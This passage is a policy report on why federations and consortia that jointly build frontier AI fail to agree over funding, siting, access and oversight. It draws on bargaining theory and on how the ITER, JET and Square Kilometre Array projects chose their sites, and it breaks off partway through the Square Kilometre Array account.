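# Coordination failures in federations that build and govern strategic AI

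## What it means for a federation to build AI jointly

Governments that want advanced artificial intelligence under their own control can build it alone or with others. Building it together spreads the cost, but the partners must agree on who pays, where the machines are located, and who may use them or switch them off. In this report, "federation" broadly means any union of countries, states or provinces that keep their own governments and budgets but build or govern something together. The "centre" is the body that acts for all the members.

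The three kinds of federation differ mostly in how much the centre can do without its members' consent. In a federal state such as the United States, the centre taxes citizens directly and can pay for a laboratory out of its own budget, though the states keep a good deal of power over land, electricity and local taxes. The European Union, the second kind, can make binding law in the fields its treaties assign to it. But every member state must agree to its long-term budget, as the Washington think tank Brookings notes in *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The third kind, a treaty consortium, is a contract between countries for a single purpose. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which a government can leave if it loses interest.

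### Strategic AI capability and its price

Strategic AI capability means the ability to build, run and judge the most powerful AI models without needing anyone else's permission. It has four parts. Frontier compute is a concentration of AI chips large enough to train or run such models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Skilled staff design the training and keep the machines working. Testing capacity is the ability to find out what a model can do, including any harm, before people rely on it. Europe is short of testing capacity. Most of the leading third-party organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

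A government can keep chips more easily than it can keep staff, who can resign. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are physical objects, so an owner can keep people away from them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share.

Compute is the expensive part of building frontier AI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the largest AI data centre now operating, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States, can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, and much of the equipment has to be replaced as chips age. Its cost model spreads the investment over the life of the equipment and arrives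 at roughly $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. The EU's programme for up to seven AI gigafactories (very large computing sites with public and private money) has a headline budget of €30 billion, or about $35 billion at the exchange rate Brookings uses, which is slightly less than the up-front cost of one such American site.

Chang (2026) reports a forecast in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the US companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will together spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026. Electricity is a second limit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's, though each country could still power a few gigawatt-scale sites.

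Costs like these push members to pool resources. Training a model is a large expense that stays the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore proposes that countries share the training and then run their own copies at home. Brookings proposes a similar division, in which countries share major training runs, computing sites and testing, and applications are left to each country.

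It is less clear whether pooling would be enough. According to the OECD post, Europe had 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, compared with 15 per cent for China and nearly three quarters for US firms. The post offers developers such as DeepSeek and Mistral as encouraging examples, because they came close to the leading models on smaller budgets. Brookings argued in September 2026 that no coalition of middle powers can match American spending, and proposed a lower goal of having enough capacity to keep a choice of suppliers. The lower goal seems safer to plan on, since the OECD post was written when US firms' announced AI investments for the year were still a little over $300 billion.

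### What the members bargain over

According to Brookings, European governments compete over where computing facilities will be built, whose national champion will lead, who will pay, whose data the partners will share and which country will get the jobs. These are distributional conflicts, meaning disputes over how to divide a project's benefits and burdens rather than whether to have the project. In joint AI projects, they concern five things: money, location, work, access and oversight.

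A member's share of the funding often determines its other shares. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which governs the EU's gigafactories, entitles each public funder to computing time in direct proportion to what it paid towards the machines.

The site is where the chips are housed. It brings construction, tax revenue and prestige, but also puts a heavy load on the local grid. Its location affects safety because the host's laws and security services cover the building. It also affects safety because, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes, a jurisdiction with no frontier developer on its soil cannot regulate models where they are made.

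Many joint projects divide work, meaning contracts and posts, by geographic return, the rule that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. This can compromise safety if a critical component, such as network security, goes to a firm chosen for its nationality when a better firm was available elsewhere.

Access covers who may use the computing time and the finished model, and on what terms. Each additional government that holds a copy of the weights adds a place where a thief could steal them, but a member without access cannot test the model or use it to defend its own networks.

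Oversight is the right to inspect the project and to interfere with it. The most important part of oversight for safety is stopping power, the legal and practical ability to halt work until someone has resolved a problem. Members who have paid for results on a deadline may be reluctant to give anyone that power.

### Coordination failure and plain disagreement

A coordination failure is an outcome that leaves all or most members worse off than another they could have agreed on. The collapse of a joint project is not necessarily a coordination failure, because sometimes the members just wanted different things.

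In a simple example, two members, North and South, can each build a small computing centre alone and gain 2 from it, in whatever unit they care about. A joint centre would give 6 to the host and 4 to the partner. Both would rather be the host, but both would also rather be the partner than build alone. If each insists on hosting until the talks break down, they build alone and get 2 each. This is a coordination failure, and a side payment of 1 from host to partner could have prevented it by leaving both with 5.

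The two might also sign a deal and still fail. Suppose they settle the quarrel by each hosting a half-sized centre, an arrangement worth 3 to each. Both do better than they would have alone, but each gets less than the 4 that the junior partner in a single centre would have received.

If South instead thinks the joint centre is dangerous, or has no use for it, South would lose 1 by joining while North would gain 3. The project is worth 2 in total, against 4 if the members build separately, so no side payment can make both better off, and South is right to refuse. The members simply disagree about the project, which calls for evidence, persuasion or a different project. Paying South to drop its objection would be a mistake, especially if the objection is about safety.

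In practice, an outsider cannot infer these numbers from what the members say. A government that wants the site has an incentive to present its demand as a matter of principle, and one with a real objection may find that its partners treat it as haggling. There is a formal theory of why bargainers fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. Delay is the most common form of the problem and the hardest to assess. Brookings warns that Europe could spend years debating how to distribute an AI initiative, by which time American and Chinese platforms would be too embedded to dislodge. This is a forecast, but it describes how coordination can fail without any member voting against a proposal.

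### Who does what in the European Union

The EU divides the relevant jobs among five bodies. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws and runs programmes. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member governments, amends and adopts laws, in most fields together with the European Parliament. The Parliament gave only an opinion on the gigafactory regulation, however, so the text is largely a bargain between the Commission and the governments. The Council of the EU amended it to provide for gigafactories spread over several countries, on condition that one site reaches full size. It also tightened the safeguards on firms from outside the EU and adjusted the voting rights of the participating states.

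EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries, some of them outside the Union, buy and run supercomputers and AI computing sites. Its Governing Board chooses who will build the AI gigafactories. Under the Council of the EU's regulation, the participating EU states hold half the votes on that choice. Approval requires a majority that includes the Union, represented by the Commission, and at least 55 per cent of those states, with at least 65 per cent of their total population. The Commission can therefore block a choice on its own, but no single government can. Each gigafactory will have a public body made up of its funders, which must approve any change of ultimate ownership, any removal of critical assets from the Union, and sensitive access deals with foreign entities.

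The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees what a model trained on the site can do, which none of those approvals covers. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the Office will try technical talks with developers first. The Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board, an advisory body, according to the Commission's page *European AI Office*.

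ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates. Its July 2026 paper on frontier AI makes recommendations to national authorities but, according to its legal notice, creates no obligations (ENISA, 2026). Under the European Commission's action plan, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026 where public authorities and operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals can try out AI for cyber defence. The platform will not check whether models comply with the AI Act.

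### How far older joint projects are a guide

Most of what is known about how governments share large projects comes from particle physics, fusion, space, aircraft and uranium enrichment. Some of it should apply well to AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, traces CERN to the fixed cost of accelerators, which outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, and sees the same pressure in AI computing. Like an accelerator, a data centre stands on one member's soil, needs a great deal of electricity and brings work to the firms that build it. Disputes over site, contracts and cost shares should therefore resemble those in earlier joint projects.

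The comparison is much weaker for what the project produces. Belfield argues that CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station are mainly scientific and have little military use, while frontier AI has a great deal, and the risk of espionage and model theft is very high. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter as a model. The United States leads that programme, and allies join in tiers that reflect what they pay. A country's tier determines how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms may bid for and how early it gets aircraft. The programme is also notorious for running late and over budget. The parallel is imperfect because a partner that receives a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which it could not do with a fighter. The project also cannot take the weights back. The copies still need chips to run on, so control of compute limits the damage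 somewhat.

Delay can also do more harm to a joint AI project than to older kinds of joint project. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a site that matched the record when negotiations opened would have less than a tenth of the record capacity two years later. Models become outdated just as fast. ENISA expects open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, to reach the level of the leading systems of mid-2026 within nine to twelve months. A fusion project that loses two years to an argument over its site still gets a reactor, though a later and more expensive one, while an AI project delayed that long may have nothing worth sharing. Evidence that older consortia survived their disputes is therefore only mildly reassuring.

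Finally, private firms lead in AI. Companies are behind all the largest data centres in Epoch AI's ranking, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A government that dislikes the terms of a joint AI project can immediately rent a better model from an American firm, as long as the US government allows it. CERN's founding members had no such commercial alternative, so members of an AI project should be quicker to leave. Those that stay will also find the firms hard to avoid. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations to build the country's own models for robotics, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which, as Brookings points out, leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

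## Why members who would all gain still fail to agree

North and South, the two members in the earlier example, may fail to build a joint centre that both want because each insists on hosting it. For years, scholars of international cooperation paid little attention to this kind of failure because most were worried about cheating. Their usual model was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, although both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it.

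The political scientist Stephen Krasner described a different obstacle in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that governments negotiating over telecommunications, satellites and the radio spectrum knew they could gain jointly but disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which one side can gain only at another's expense. A centre in North and a centre in South are two such points. More studies of the benefits would not help North and South choose, since both already know that either centre is better than building alone.

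Krasner uses national power to explain which countries get their way. Countries agreed on common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no government could decide alone how to divide them, and the rules changed as power shifted. They did not agree on rules for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and countries disagreed about basic principles. By the same reasoning, a member with spare electricity and the money to buy its own chips should get better terms in a joint AI project than a member that could build nothing alone.

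### Why a longer future can delay a deal

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments nearly always face two obstacles: they have to agree on which deal to make, and then they have to hold one another to it. A long future makes the deal easier to enforce, because members who expect to work together for decades lose more if a breach ends the partnership. But it also makes the bargaining harder, because whoever gets the better deal will enjoy it for longer.

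Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Each side holds out for the deal it prefers, and both go without the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. If the payoffs of North and South are yearly gains, the host gets 6, the partner gets 4 and a side building alone gets 2. A side that gives in gets 4 a year, so it forgoes 2 for each year it holds out. If the other side gives in first, the side that held out gains an extra 2 a year permanently. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, meaning that next year's gains count about a tenth less than this year's, that extra 2 a year is worth 20 today.

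Holding out for another year is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other side gives in during that year is at least 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. When both sides are balanced on that edge, the chance that one or the other gives in is about 20 per cent a year, and the average wait is five years. If they care more about the future and discount it at 5 per cent, the prize doubles to 40 and the average wait doubles to ten years. In general:

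Expected delay = D / (r × (w₁ + w₂))

Here D is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, r is the discount rate, and w₁ and w₂ are each side's yearly loss from waiting instead of accepting the worse deal. In the example, the delay also uses up everything hosting would have added, so on average each side ends up no better off than if it had accepted the junior role on the first day.

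The same game has other equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour on its own) where one side gives in immediately, so long delay is not inevitable. Delay is also short when the loss from going without a deal is large compared with the amount in dispute. In one of Fearon's examples, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the sides agree within a year 63 per cent of the time even in the slowest equilibrium.

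Agreement also comes faster when the gains will be available only for a short time. AI chips age within a few years, so members have little reason to hold out for long over a single machine. But if they expect the first site to attract every later one, they are bargaining over decades of investment, so they have more reason to hold out. A fixed term or a rotating host might therefore speed up a deal, though a member near the end of its term would have less reason to keep the rules.

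This model allows only two deals, whereas real governments can split differences and offer money. Fearon accepts that in the standard models, bargainers who know each other's position and can make any offer agree at once. But governments rarely know how badly the others need a deal, and each can hold out to show that it can manage without one. The side that loses less from having no deal waits longer and usually gets its way. When Fearon adds this uncertainty to models with many possible offers, some still produce long delays and others do not, so the theory leaves open whether a wider choice of offers would prevent them.

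The historical record suggests that bargaining is often a larger problem than cheating. Fearon cites Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne's study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit, which found little sign that fear of cheating had held up the talks. But governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they don't expect to be able to enforce, so a sample of serious negotiations will make cheating look rarer than it is. This bias matters for AI because a partner that secretly copies model weights may leave no trace. Where governments doubt that they could enforce a deal, Fearon expects them to sign vague agreements or not to bargain at all.

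### Local benefits and a shared bill

Members can also build too much if they avoid a quarrel over the site by giving each member one. Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981) explained this kind of waste with their "law of 1/n" in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*. Chen and Malhotra (2007) set out its assumptions in *The Law of k/n*: each project benefits only its own district, all n districts share the cost, and the legislature lets each representative choose the size of the local project. As the number of districts grows, each pays a smaller share of the cost of its own project and asks for a bigger one.

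Suppose seven members each get a computing site, and x is the spending on one site in billions of euros. An extra euro brings the host a benefit of 3 − x euros, which falls as spending rises. The efficient level of spending is where an extra euro returns exactly one euro, so 3 − x = 1 and x = 2. A host that pays only a seventh of the bill keeps spending until 3 − x = 1/7, or x ≈ 2.86. Each euro spent between €2 billion and €2.86 billion costs more than it returns, and the loss per euro rises steadily from zero to six sevenths of a euro. The total waste is therefore the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.857 × 0.857, or about €0.37 billion per site.

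| Members sharing the bill | Size each host asks for (€ billion) | Waste per site (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2.86 | 0.37 |
| 27 | 2.96 | 0.46 |

Together the seven members spend €20 billion, though the efficient total is €14 billion. Each gains €1.63 billion after paying its share, but would gain €2 billion if they all kept to the efficient total. A cap would make them all better off, but no member gains by trimming its own request alone. These figures exclude the extra cost of dividing up the work, which by one rule of thumb makes a project's total cost rise with the square root of the number of partners.

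Tests of the law have given mixed results. Chen and Malhotra cite a study of American city councils in which a council 1 per cent larger spent 0.11 to 0.32 per cent more per resident. In US states, spending rises with the number of seats in the upper chamber but not in the lower. Chen and Malhotra attribute this to the fact that several lower-chamber districts sit inside each upper-chamber district, so a lower-chamber member has to share the benefit of a local project with neighbours. Crowley (2019), in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, accounts for how hard it is to pass a large spending package and predicts that spending does not rise in a straight line with the number of seats.

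A more basic objection is that the law depends on local benefits and shared costs. In *Public Goods and the Law of 1/n* (2008), James Snyder and David Primo questioned how far it extends to public goods, which benefit everyone. Chen and Malhotra report from an earlier version of the paper that the effect can disappear if districts bear part of the cost themselves or if benefits spill over into other districts.

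With both changes, the law can reverse, so that adding members shrinks the project. Suppose the host pays half the cost of its site, all members including the host split the other half equally, and they all share the benefit equally. With two members, the host pays 75 cents of each euro and receives half the benefit, so it builds until its share of the marginal benefit, (3 − x)/2, equals 0.75, which gives x = 1.5. With three members x falls to 1, and with five it falls to zero.

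Whether a joint AI programme builds too much or too little depends on who pays and who benefits. The EU allocates computing time in proportion to funding, which weakens the incentive to ask for an oversized site. Some incentive remains because the host still gets the construction work and the prestige.

### The joint-decision trap

Members that notice the waste may be unable to stop it. From 1969, the West German federal government and the states, or Länder, jointly planned and paid for some programmes. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) found the same faults in these programmes as in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. It traced them to two conditions: the centre could act only with the consent of the member governments, and that consent had to be unanimous or nearly so.

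Requiring unanimity protects members from loss in a single decision, because a failure to agree leaves everyone free to go their own way. In a continuing programme that members cannot easily leave, a failure to agree leaves the old policy in force. One member that still benefits from it can then block a change long after the policy has stopped making sense. Members may also have given up their power to deal with the problem at home.

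By the early 1970s, West Germany's federal and state (Länder) governments had agreed on economic criteria for deciding which areas should receive regional aid, and most of the money went to the eastern border and to areas with little industry. After the 1974 recession, unemployment in some old industrial regions became much worse than in many of the subsidised areas, but the governments could not agree to move money away from existing recipients, so the federal government had to add new programmes on top of the old ones. Scharpf found that the Länder preferred simple formulas, such as equal money per head, and that when those broke down, each insisted on keeping at least what it already had.

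An AI programme with the same habits would leave computing sites with the members that first won them and fund better locations only with new money. It is less clear whether the EU fits this description. Its governments choose gigafactories by weighted majority, which formally removes one of Scharpf's conditions, but its long-term budget still needs unanimous agreement. Scharpf doubted that majority rules would change much, because German ministries had sought near-unanimity even where the law let them outvote each other. But he also noted that Community governments were apparently outvoted quite often on routine matters after the 1986 reforms, so governments do not always seek near-unanimity.

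The remedies Scharpf describes are demanding. Members do better when they look for the best solution to a common problem and decide separately how to divide the costs and benefits. This is easiest when they feel equally vulnerable to an outside threat, or when they agree on a fair sharing formula while there is enough growth for everyone to gain. Cooperation is also more stable if a majority could overrule a stubborn minority as a last resort, or if one member is strong enough to lead.

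A government can win changes by threatening to leave, as Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher did in the European Community, but only if the others believe the threat. Scharpf thought gradual reform could not remove the joint-decision trap, because governments would lose some control at each step. He thought escaping it would take either a large reform with short-term losses or an outside shock.

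Scharpf limits his argument to continuing arrangements that are hard to leave. A new AI consortium whose members can leave and rent a commercial model is therefore not yet in the joint-decision trap. If its members cannot agree, Fearon's account of holding out for better terms better explains the failure.

### Common benefits and separate bills

When members share a benefit but each pays for it out of its own budget, they usually spend too little. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses NATO as its main case. A force that deters an attack on one ally also protects the others, whether or not they paid for it.

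Their example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same price for defence. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 10 units alone and Little Atlantis 4. In an alliance, if Big Atlantis buys its 10, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought, so it buys none and Big Atlantis pays for everything. The alliance also has too little defence, because Big Atlantis stops buying when another unit is no longer worth the price to itself, even if it would be worth it to the two countries together. When defence spending leaves less for other spending, the smaller ally still contributes something, but usually less than its share.

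NATO's 1964 figures broadly fit this pattern. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7 per cent, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, one of the poorest and smallest members, spent 7.7 per cent, so size does not explain everything. Olson and Zeckhauser also make an exception for times of extreme danger. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew, although by their usual logic it should have cut back.

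Some parts of a joint AI project benefit every member, whoever pays for them. If one member pays for research that makes models safer and publishes the results, the others can use them for free. Computing time is different, because an hour that one laboratory uses is not available to another. A federation that leaves every member to fund its own contribution could therefore find that members compete for computing sites but few offer to pay for safety testing.

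### How contributions combine

Olson and Zeckhauser add up what the allies provide. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some common goods depend only on the largest contribution, and others only on the smallest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this distinction to computer security and explains it with city walls. If everyone builds one wall and its strength depends on all the work put in, protection depends on the sum of the efforts. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest part of a single wall, protection depends on the weakest link.

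A joint AI project involves all of these kinds of good. Computing time for many small jobs adds up across sites. The benefit from safety methods that everyone can copy depends on the best one, since a second, inferior method adds little. The secrecy of model weights is close to a weakest-link good, because a thief needs only one copy.

In Varian's model, when security depends on the best single effort, the member with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. When security depends on the weakest effort, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because the others gain nothing by paying for more protection than it does. In this second case, adding members makes the system less reliable if their costs differ, because it becomes more likely that one of them finds security expensive.

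In a weakest-link problem, members who slack at least harm themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free riding when the smallest contribution counted and the most when the largest did. That is reassuring only if all members value secrecy, and a member that joined mainly for the construction work might not. Varian shows that making members liable for any failure is not enough in general to produce the right level of care. A better rule is to set a common standard and hold only those who fall below it liable. A federation could apply the same idea by refusing to send weights to any site that fails a security inspection.

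### Illustration: 280,000 chips at one site or seven

Training a large model adds a further case, in which contributions below a threshold are useless. Suppose a federation can afford 280,000 chips and a training run needs 100,000 of them working together. With all the chips at one site, the federation can do two runs at once and have 80,000 chips left over. If it instead splits them equally among seven hosts (the EU plans at most seven gigafactories), each host gets 40,000 chips and the federation cannot do even one run.

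The loss grows unevenly with the number of sites. Two sites of 140,000 can still do one run each, while three of about 93,000 can do none. An unequal split might also work, since one site of 100,000 and six of 30,000 would allow one run and give every member a site. The EU's requirement that a gigafactory spread over several countries include one full-size site follows the same logic.

The 100,000-chip threshold is an assumption. Better methods could lower it, and competition to build larger models could raise it. The example's most important weakness is that it assumes a model must be trained at one site. If fast network links let distant sites train one model together without much loss of efficiency, three of the seven sites could supply 120,000 chips between them, and the threshold would no longer favour one location. Splitting the chips among sites also does little harm if members mainly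 want to run finished models for their own users, because smaller sites can do that.

### Illustration: seven copies of the weights

Suppose all seven sites hold the same model weights, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance per year of having them stolen. The chance that all seven keep them safe for a year is 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 30 per cent, against 5 per cent with one site. To bring the overall risk back to 5 per cent, each site would need to cut its own risk to about 0.7 per cent.

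The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the weakest assumption is that the sites' risks are independent. If all the sites run the same software and the same hidden flaw accounts for all the danger, they are safe or exposed together, and the overall risk stays near 5 per cent. If thieves have the resources for only one attempt and pick the worst-defended site, the overall risk equals the risk at that site. Spreading a fixed security budget over seven sites could raise the risk at each one, and at 10 per cent per site the overall risk would be about 52 per cent. A single site, however, could attract more attackers because it is the only target.

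Extra copies help protect against a fire, sabotage or a host that cuts off its partners, because the members need only one copy to survive. They could get some of that protection from one well-guarded backup and let the other sites use the model remotely without holding the weights. Training across sites solves the chip problem, but if every site kept a full copy of the model during training, it would be harder to limit the number of copies, and the theft problem could get worse.

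### Why side payments often fail

In principle, the members should be able to settle most of these quarrels by compensating one another. If a single site creates more value than seven, the host can share the surplus and leave every member better off. The ITER partners used such a deal to settle where their fusion reactor would go. In Scharpf's account, Germany accepted a costly common farm policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial exports. That bargain helped hold the European Community together, although by 1984 farm support took up 65 per cent of Community spending.

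Members may struggle to agree on a price for cooperation, because a member that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Paying can also become a habit. The West German federal government repeatedly bought the Länder's support for national policies, and its share of total tax revenue fell from 53 per cent in 1970 to 48 per cent in 1983.

Some losses are hard to compensate. Scharpf mentions the loss of sovereignty and established ways of working, which have no obvious monetary value, and projects whose costs are certain but whose benefits are vague. An AI project could easily involve both, since a member would give up control over a site now in return for access to a model that nobody has built yet. Scharpf adds a third case, in which the members face an overall loss and each keeps bargaining to avoid its share.

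Partners may not believe even a generous offer. The member hosting a shared AI site can promise the others access for twenty years, but once the site is running, it may be able to demand better terms for itself. Fearon treats this fear as separate from ordinary haggling. A government may refuse a deal that benefits it today because it expects the other side to use its stronger position against it later. A larger upfront payment helps only if it covers that risk, and partners might value independent control of the access system more.

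Finally, members often want something they can show at home in return for agreeing, such as a site, a contract or their own copy of the model, and granting these requests changes the project. Putting forty thousand chips in each of seven countries may win all seven votes but leave no site able to train the model. Giving each government a copy of the weights creates seven targets for thieves. Cash would avoid both problems, but in the EU the money would have to come from the host's own taxpayers or from a common budget that any government can block.

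## How shared research facilities got their sites

Governments have often been in North and South's position, usually because they all wanted a telescope, an accelerator or a fusion machine and each wanted to host it. Their contests tend to end in one of five ways: the winner pays the loser, everyone waits until one side gives in, the members divide the facility, they draw lots, or they pick a winner and later lose the project. Real contests mix these endings, but one predominates in each of the following cases.

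### ITER: paying the loser

ITER is an experimental reactor intended to show that nuclear fusion can yield more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. ITER's *28 June 2005*, a history on the project's website, lists four rival sites at the outset: one in Canada, two in Europe and one in Japan. In November 2003, the EU's research ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache, in southern France, over Spain's site. Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions to the reactor. Canada withdrew a month after the vote.

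That left Cadarache and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. The six partners were evenly split, with China and Russia supporting the European site and South Korea and the United States supporting the Japanese one, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). By ITER's account, negotiations took a year and a half from December 2003. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* reports that Europe at times looked ready to go ahead without the partners that preferred Rokkasho. Japan conceded in June 2005. Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, told Physics Today that more delay would have seriously harmed both ITER and the wider fusion programme.

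Japan also got favorable terms. *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (Ministerial Meeting for ITER, 2005) sets out these terms, which moved a tenth of the orders and a tenth of the posts from Europe to Japan without raising Japan's financial contribution.

| | Europe (host) | Japan | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of construction cost | 50% | 10% | 10% |
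| Share of component orders | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of staff | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to hold many of the governing council's meetings in Japan. It also accepted weighted voting that would keep it from dominating the council, which partly addressed the fear that a host will use its position to demand better terms later. Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into a parallel research programme in Japan. If the partners later built a demonstration power plant together, Europe would support Japan's bid to host it.

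Construction was then expected to cost €4.6 billion, according to the Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005). A tenth of the orders was therefore worth roughly €370 million to €460 million, depending on whether total orders include the cost of the site. Europe's €339 million for research in Japan was about 7 per cent of the construction estimate. The sources disagree slightly on how much the host had to pay. The institute counts site costs within Europe's half, with France paying half of them, whereas the ministers' paper puts site preparation on top of that half.

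Europe and Japan agreed on these terms in May 2005, while both sites were formally still candidates, and the paper refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host". Setting the terms before choosing the site partly addresses the problem that a member expecting compensation exaggerates its losses. A government that could end up in either role has less reason to inflate the loser's compensation, because it might have to provide it. It is uncertain how much this mattered, since the negotiators may already have guessed who would concede.

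The bargain kept the reactor on one site but limited the choice of suppliers, because Japan's wishes would guide which extra components its firms made, as long as this helped the project run smoothly. The partners had planned well before the deal to contribute finished parts, so the bargain does not explain the defective parts that later troubled ITER and its safety regulator.

### JET: waiting for someone to give way

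The Joint European Torus, or JET, was an earlier and smaller fusion machine built under the European Community's nuclear research programme, Euratom. Its design team began work in 1973 at Culham, near Oxford, and completed the conceptual design in 1975. The governments did not choose a site until October 1977.

*The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983) lists a committee's ratings of six candidate sites. The European Commission favoured Ispra, its own research centre in northern Italy, which had excellent ratings for electricity supply and living conditions. Britain, France and Germany objected. Alex Eadie, a junior British energy minister, told Parliament that Ispra had no relevant experience in fusion (Hansard, 1976). The member governments' representatives in Brussels then backed a site with an existing fusion laboratory. Ispra had none, and by March 1977 the choice was between Culham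 and Garching, near Munich.

The new test gave less weight to one aspect of safety. The committee had rated Culham and Garching only fair for safe handling of tritium (a radioactive fuel) and other radioactive material, while it rated the other four sites very good or excellent. These were only initial ratings, because the partners later revised one of them and required the host to bring its site up to an agreed minimum. Fusion expertise was a legitimate reason to prefer Culham or Garching, but governments that wanted to exclude Ispra had a motive to choose a criterion it would fail, regardless of how the sites ranked on safety.

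The members had already provisionally agreed in October 1976 that the Community would pay 80 per cent of JET's cost, the host an extra 10 per cent and the national fusion laboratories the rest. The host would also prepare the site and take over the buildings and liabilities when the project ended. The host's extra payment made hosting less attractive, but it went to the project and not to the country that lost the site, so it gave neither Britain nor Germany a reason to concede.

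Britain also opposed the Commission's proposal for breaking the deadlock. If the governments could not agree by the end of 1976, the Commission would choose the site on the recommendation of a two-thirds majority of JET's council. Eadie rejected this as contrary to the Community's decision-making principles. Ministers met in March 1977 but again failed to agree, because some wanted to settle the management structure first. One British MP blamed smaller countries' anger over Britain's position on farm prices, but Eadie said he had been assured that farm policy played no part, according to Hansard (1977).

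The heads of government failed to agree in June and the foreign ministers in September. On 25 October the research ministers chose Culham. Earlier that month, Britain had helped Germany after terrorists hijacked a Lufthansa aircraft to Mogadishu. Gratitude may have settled the choice after two years of negotiation had failed to, but Sheffield, who includes Britain's help in the chronology, does not say that it changed Germany's position.

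Most of the damage fell on the design team. Europhysics News (1977) described its members as living "hand to mouth" in mid-1977, after an extension of just two months. An opposition MP had told Parliament that spring that the team was breaking up. When the same MP asked in January 1978 how many people Culham had lost, Eadie had no figures (Hansard, 1978). Sheffield judges that the disagreement nearly ended the project. The financial cost is harder to trace. JET's estimated cost rose from about 185 million to 200 million European units of account between January 1977 and January 1979, but this was due to inflation, not redesign.

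JET's construction began in 1978 and went well, and the machine started operating on schedule in 1983. Sheffield concluded that future projects should avoid vetoes and use a carefully designed majority vote. Sheffield added that a site needs only to meet the minimum requirements, so "the best site is the site chosen". That seems right when the candidates are close in quality and the host can fix its site's weaknesses. It would be bad advice if the minimum requirements left out something important, such as security.

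Europhysics News compared JET with a dispute at CERN in the late 1960s over its next large accelerator. Unlike JET, CERN already had a shared international site and managed to appoint a project leader who could then bring the governments together.

### The Square Kilometre Array: dividing the telescope

The Square Kilometre Array is a radio telescope made of many linked antennas. By 2006 its planners had narrowed the possible hosts to Australia, bidding with New Zealand, and South Africa, bidding with several African partners. They hoped to choose by 2008 but postponed the decision to 2010 and then to 2012, mainly because they needed more measurements of the sites and governments were not ready to commit money.

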